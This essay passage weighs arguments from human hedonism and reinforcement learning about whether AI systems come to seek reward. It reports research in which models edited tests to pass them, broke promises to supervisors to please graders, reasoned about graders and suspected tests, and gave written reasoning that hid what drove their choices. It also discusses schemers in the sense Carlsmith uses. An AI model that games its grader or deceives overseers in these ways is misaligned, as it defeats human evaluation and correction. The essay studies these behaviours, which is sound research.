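Turner's argument is therefore incompatible with inferential hedonism, the view that people want other things only as means to pleasure, and assumes something close to reinforcement hedonism. But Garson thinks that a desire fades if it loses its link to pleasure, whereas Turner needs only the claim that reward helped to form it. Garson also says that *all* ultimate desires depend on pleasure, while Turner's argument would still work if reward were one of several things that shape what people want. However, the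 less of human motivation comes from reward, the less we can learn from humans about training AI with reward.

### The limits of the comparison

Turner added a note to his essay in September 2023 saying that it concerns "model-free" policy-gradient methods. These adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. But an agent can learn goals or strategies that aren't part of its training method. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. If it has no memory, it learns to pull the left lever, and when the rewards swap, it keeps pulling left until more training changes its weights. If it also receives a record of its recent rewards, and the rewards swap often during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures without further changes to its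 weights. The training method is the same in both cases, but only the second network uses information about reward to decide what to do.

An agent that plans ahead may not pursue reward either. *Reward Function Design* explains that in many systems, an agent judges possible plans by a learned estimate of their value, not by the reward they would actually bring. Training pushes the estimate towards the real reward, but the two can differ in situations unlike those the agent has met. The agent could then plan skilfully for something that no longer goes along with reward.

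Turner has since given up one of his reasons for doubting that agents will seek reward. He had thought that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would develop other goals first. That is roughly true of people, who come to care about friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already learned the concept of reward from human writing when its reinforcement learning starts. Some of its reasoning may be about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. In the follow-up post, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

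This weakens the argument from people to AI more than it might seem. The pizza example depends on what the eater is thinking about. If an agent that knows it is in training often thinks about its score, Turner's own account of learning implies that it could come to want a high score.

### Whether human goals come from reward learning

In a comment on Turner's 2022 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that humans are weak evidence about what reward does to an agent. Human brains, he wrote, don't seem to be purely the product of learning from a built-in reward. Evolution selected whole minds, and there is no reason to expect that the best design used only reinforcement learning. People's desire for their children's success and their fear of death don't look to him like things they learned from reward. If these desires have some other source, we can learn little from them about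 the effects of reward.

Turner replied that he wasn't claiming that people are pure reinforcement learners. He also said that complicated behaviour doesn't require a complicated learning process, since a language model is far more complicated than the procedure that trains it. The researcher Steve Byrnes questioned what "pure" means. The code for an agent that learns from reward usually includes other parts, such as one that learns to predict the world, and programmers still call the whole thing a reinforcement-learning agent. By that standard the brain might count as one too, even though some of its functions, such as controlling heart rate, are inborn. Byrnes thinks that reward during a person's life has an outsized effect on their goals, though he agrees that it isn't the only thing that matters. He would claim only that such agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

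Byrnes's reply answers the complaint about the word, but it doesn't show that people's concern for their children came from reward. How strongly the human example supports Turner depends on how likely people would be to care about the outside world even if agents that learn from reward usually ended up wanting mainly reward. If that likelihood is 80 per cent, because evolution would have built in concern for children and other things anyway, then the fact that people do care about such things can multiply the odds in Turner's favour by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who began with even odds would move to at most about 56 per cent. If the likelihood is only 20 per cent, the odds could rise by a factor of up to five, taking the same person to about 83 per cent. The real figure is unknown, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

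If Sober and Wilson are right that natural selection gave parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, hedonism is false. But that desire didn't come from reward, so it is little help to Turner. A desire would help him if people acquired it through reward and then wanted its object for its own sake. The miser's desire for money and Helen's concern for Edith may be examples.

### Training selects what scores well

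The third argument for expecting reward-seeking says nothing about human beings.

1. Training strengthens whatever in an agent leads to high scores.
2. An agent that understands its training and chooses the actions it expects to score highest will tend to outscore one that simply tries to do the task.
3. So training will tend to strengthen the choice of actions for their expected score.

Christiano gave this argument in the same comment. He thought the second premise was true because the reward never matches the intended task perfectly. Suppose an assistant writes 100 reports, and in 90 cases the grader gives top marks to what the user needs. In the other ten, the grader prefers something else, perhaps a report that leaves out an awkward doubt. An assistant that always writes what the user needs will get top marks 90 times, and one that predicts the grader perfectly will get them 100 times.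 But one that predicts the grader correctly only 85 per cent of the time will get them 85 times, so training will favour the assistant that writes what the user needs.

The reasoning about tomatoes and the rain gauge gives a different result for AI. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, but training favours agents that get high scores, so an agent may do better by tracking the score than by tracking the task. The principle that Sober and Wilson used against hedonism in parents is therefore a reason to expect reward-seeking in AI, if the agent can tell what will score well.

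Turner objects that selecting for something need not produce agents that aim at it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, and people don't try to maximise their genetic fitness. Christiano replied that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. It may also matter that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas language models know what a reward is. Turner objects more specifically that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always goes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much as seeking reward. This is right if the two always go together, but Christiano called that an extremely strong condition.

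An agent might avoid situations in which the task and the score diverge. Turner describes an agent that has learned to want raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and could go through a maze to reach a blueberry, which earns 100. If it foresees that the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, and so leave it with fewer raspberries, it may stay out of the maze, and training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. A commenter, Jacob Cannell, replied that any agent able to foresee this change would also foresee the higher reward and go and get it. But foreseeing the reward would motivate the agent only if it wanted reward, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter made the better objection that an agent can't avoid these situations if small gaps between the task and the score turn up nearly every time, as they may when people rate its answers.

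Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns how the agent chooses and doesn't show that the agent ultimately wants reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this clear in an earlier study of deception, *Scheming AIs* (2023). His "training-gamers" are AIs that understand their training and try to score well on whatever feedback signal it uses. Some of them want a good score for its own sake. Others, whom he calls schemers, want power later and expect good scores now to help them get it. He worried that many different goals could give an AI this motive, and he put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a capable, goal-directed AI trained by the standard methods of the time. Since the two kinds of training-gamer can behave alike during training, high scores don't reveal which kind an AI is.

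Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalized this reasoning in 2025 with their behavioral selection model. To predict an AI's motives, they proposed asking which patterns of thought produce behaviour that leads training to keep those patterns. The candidates include reward-seeking, long-term goals that make good scores useful, and a mixture of narrower drives, none of them about reward, that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three can fit the training equally well, so selection alone doesn't determine which one an AI will have. It also matters which patterns are likely to arise in the first place, and whether some are easier for a network to represent or need less reasoning.

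The third argument is therefore weaker than it may seem from its premises, though it avoids the problems of the other two. No discovery about Peter or Maria would refute it. Someone who rejects it has to show that seeking reward doesn't score better, or that training often fails to find what scores best.

### Reward signals as evidence of value

In a talk in May 2026, the philosopher De Font-Reaulx proposed that the dispute arises from expecting reward to play two roles. Reward has to be a simple signal that corrects an animal's estimates, as the cheese corrects the mouse's, but it is also supposed to be what the animal is trying to get. He doubts that any one thing in us does both.

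He rejects the view that reward consists of inborn signals triggered by food, sex and bodily harm. These signals are simple enough to do the first job. But if they are also what we are trying to get, then people pursue science and love merely as means to them. He calls this a familiar objection from the debate over psychological hedonism. The view also implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signals. He also rejects the view that reward is the achievement of our ultimate goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. We learn many of these goals, and if learning requires a target, it is hard to see how we could have learned the first ones.

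His own view is that reward signals are evidence of what he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the eye. Light on the retina leads you to believe that a tree is ten metres away, and your belief is about the tree, not your retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste leads you to rate a food more highly, but you are trying to get value, not the taste signal. You can also revise the rating by reasoning. Someone who reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite. On this view, a sensible person wouldn't press the button, because the resulting signal would be misleading evidence, like a known optical illusion.

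He also shows mathematically that learning from evidence can work. Temporal-difference learning still reaches the right values under simple conditions if the signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is consistently misleading. In his example, healthy eating has basic value for an agent, but the agent's signal responds to sugar.

De Font-Reaulx's use of the objection to hedonism shows that one can't settle what reward does in people without taking a position on what they want. A hedonist would say that people pursue science and love as means to pleasure. The objection therefore succeeds only if people want some of these things for their own sake, and his proposal offers no new evidence that they do.

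The proposal also resembles hedonism in holding that every desire aims at the same thing. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value need not exist. He imagines Kurt, who spends his life pursuing holiness, and says we can explain what Kurt does whether or not anything is holy. But he defines basic value as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. If he said only that, the claim that people pursue it would be as empty as the claim that people are moved by whatever moves them. His theory avoids this because it predicts that people will want a pleasure less once they learn that it is misleading evidence. Addicts and compulsive scrollers often know this about their pleasures and keep going. He counts such behaviour as pathological, but he would need an independent way to decide when it is.

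On his theory, an AI that rationally treated its reward as evidence would have no reason to tamper with it, just as someone who wants to know the temperature has no reason to hold a match under the thermometer. The theory shows that an agent can learn from reward without wanting it, but it doesn't imply that training will produce an AI that rationally treats its reward as evidence.

### From people to machines

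Psychological hedonism is a universal claim about people, so one parent who ultimately wants her child to live is enough to refute it. Her case also shows that a creature that learns partly from reward need not want only reward. It doesn't show how common or how strong such other desires are, since she might be one in a thousand, or might want pleasure more on most days. An AI could likewise care about its task for its own sake and still choose a higher score whenever the two conflicted.

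Psychological hedonism, even if true, also wouldn't by itself show that AI systems will seek reward. It would support that prediction only if pleasure played the same role in the brain that reward plays in training, and if people's hedonism didn't come from some other feature of the brain. Even then, the prediction would cover only agents that learn as people do.

The comparison also leaves out differences between training and a human life. Training may push much harder in one direction than a life does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's tendency to side with its grader rose during training. Developers also choose what earns reward and can try to keep the signal out of the agent's reach, whereas nobody chose what pleases humans.

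## Testing for reward-seeking in language models, and what the tests show about motive

Suppose a coding assistant writes clear, correct programs and its grader gives them high marks. The assistant may be trying to write good programs or trying to get high marks, and its work looks the same either way. The same difficulty arose with Peter, who might have cleared the gutters out of concern for his neighbour or for fear of feeling guilty.

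To find out what an assistant is trying to achieve, researchers need a case in which it believes that its grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another. More examples of good work won't help. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and this became obvious only when the researchers moved the coin.

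In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, published a way of creating such cases.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest method would be to tell the model in its instructions that the grader and the users disagree. But a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want, so the researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through further training.

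1. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model turns each authority's side of the story into about 4,600 invented documents, such as style guides, memos and news articles.
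3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to treat the story as fact.
4. They train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
5. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses list comprehensions.

If the first copy uses them in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in favour of the grader is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader and followed the users would show a gap in the other direction.

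The documents need two authorities because an earlier version had a problem. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it started using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users shared the grader's taste. It can't reason this way if it believes that users want the opposite. The documents also never describe how AI systems behave, because the model might copy the description.

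To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a change in the gap is more informative than its size.

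### Breaking a promise for the grader

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. But on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

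The researchers also tested promise-keeping, which matters more than coding style. In one task, the model needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, but a supervisor will grant them only if it promises never to use that tool. It can't finish the task without breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

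| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the model cares only about finishing | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| Prediction if it cares only about honesty | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Prediction if it follows the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Prediction if it follows the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
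| Early checkpoint broke its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a model that follows the grader. It broke the promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, so the odds were about 68 times as high in the first. For the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. The late checkpoint was also far more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

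The early checkpoint's percentages are hard to interpret on their own because, before it saw any documents, it broke the promise much more often than in either condition. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest in both. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its original rate, so the striking result is that it broke the promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader would mark it down.

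The late checkpoint may simply have been better at recalling the documents, since it mentioned them more often in its reasoning. The researchers repeated their analysis of coding style using only the runs in which a model recalled the documents correctly, and the gap still grew. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs, so the check is weak. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

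According to a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3, which had been through safety training, scored lower in that environment than the two checkpoints. The discussion also quotes OpenAI and Apollo researchers who saw reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though they had not studied this in depth.

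### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks that rewarded them for code that passed certain tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preferences when building lists. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

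The documents never mentioned cheating, and editing a test is unrelated to how one builds a list. So gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than a trick for passing tests. This gives some support to the argument that training favours whatever scores well, although the Kimi result shows the effect can be small.

### Advantages over experiments on people

Batson tested people's motives by removing one selfish reason for helping at a time. He had to compare different people, often about eleven in each group, and could never be sure they believed what he told them about escape or secrecy. Højmark's team started with identical copies of one model, ran each about 300 times on the promise task, and could ask each copy what it now believed.

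This comes close to an experiment that nobody can do on Peter, which is to convince him that he would feel no guilt and see whether he still clears the gutters. With a model, researchers can make a copy that is convinced of the equivalent and watch what it does. They can also compare the model with a version saved earlier in its training, which is impossible with Peter.

Training on thousands of documents may change more than one belief, so the method faces a version of Batson's problem. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the models broadly before and after this training. They searched about 80,000 runs for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake and found one, but the search could detect only suspicions that a model wrote down.

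A model's recognising a test is a more serious problem when the conflict between the grader and users appears in the prompt. In that setup, a later OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, favoured the grader over users by 40 points. After the researchers added a short phrase hinting at a hidden task, it favoured users by 5 points. Future models may learn to distrust invented documents too, and the researchers are unsure how long their method will keep working.

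### Whether the grader's approval is an end or a means

The late checkpoint may want the grader's approval for its own sake, which would make it a terminal reward-seeker. Or it may want approval so that its developers don't retrain it, or so that they give it more freedom later. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds similar motives, such as a model wanting training to reinforce its own actions, or wanting to be deployed.

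The test shows that the model's beliefs about the grader cause its choice, as an experiment might show that fear of guilt causes Peter's. It doesn't show the model's ultimate motive, which is the kind of motive hedonists and pluralists argue about.

One could extend the method by giving a copy the further belief that its score will affect neither its training nor its future use. A model that sought approval only as a means to something else would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader, but a terminal reward-seeker would. But if the copy kept pleasing the grader, habit could also explain it. Emma kept obeying her community's norms after she stopped believing that God would punish her, and a model might likewise keep pleasing graders after its original reason had gone.

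The answer may also vary between tasks for the same model. The researchers note that a model might think about users in ordinary conversation and about graders when programming, so they describe reward-seeking as a tendency within a particular kind of task. Experiments on a few kinds of task therefore could not show that a model ultimately wants nothing but its grader's approval.

### What models write about their graders

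Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers something like Peter's account of himself. In one run of the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise, and broke it. The researchers chose this example for its clarity. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in front of the model. They found that it increased over this part of o3's training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that signs of the model suspecting a test rose from 2 per cent at the early checkpoint to 20.6 per cent at the late one.

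A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how strongly the grader influences it. On tasks designed to tempt them, the o3 checkpoints mentioned trying to satisfy a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but acted to satisfy one in 39 to 42 per cent. They also mentioned it at roughly the same rate early and late in training, although the test with invented documents showed a large change. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic sampled training runs of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 5 per cent of them, found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned.

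*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a result much like the one with the stockings. When the example questions in a prompt always listed the correct answer first, models became more likely to choose the first answer. In other experiments, researchers put clues to the answer in the question. The models relied on these clues, but their written reasoning usually did not mention this.

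A model's admission that it seeks reward is better evidence of its motives than a denial. A model that wanted approval would expect to get it by saying "I want to help the user," so it would say this whether or not it was true. In one test, a model reasoned that it should choose the option that favored users because graders would reward that answer. Anyone who saw only its choice would have thought it cared about users.

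### Whether models can report their own states

The three versions of gpt-oss-120b with planted goals described those goals fairly accurately. When researchers asked which authority each version tried to please, the one trained to please the grader named the grader 99 per cent of the time, the one trained to please the leadership named the leadership 94 per cent, and the one trained to please users named users 82 per cent. Their training included no such questions, but it did include reasoning that presented pleasing the authority as the model's own goal, so their answers may repeat what they had learned to write.

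A better test uses preferences that nobody could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported the weights accurately. This is close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for stockbrokers. The models did better than the women who rated the job applicant, whose reports mostly matched what an outsider would have guessed. Plunkett's team note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own decisions. This affects whether the reports count as introspection, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model gives weight to.

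Other results conflict. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models do have special access to how they would behave, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks or models.

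Some researchers change a model's internal state directly and ask whether it notices. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a particular concept to the internal activity of Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues then tested four open models, and in some trials they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its internal activity. The models often still said that someone had tampered with their internal activity, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. But *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same while altering the internal activity, and found that the models' reports changed with it. The paper argues that the models process information about their own states before answering.

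Even a model that could reliably report which concept was active inside it might not be able to tell which of its goals were ultimate. To find out, it would have to predict which goals it would still have if it stopped believing that approval led to anything else. Peter has to make the same kind of prediction about guilt, but researchers could check the model's. They could ask the model whether it would still try to please a grader whose scores had no consequences, then train a copy to believe that the scores had none and see what the copy did.
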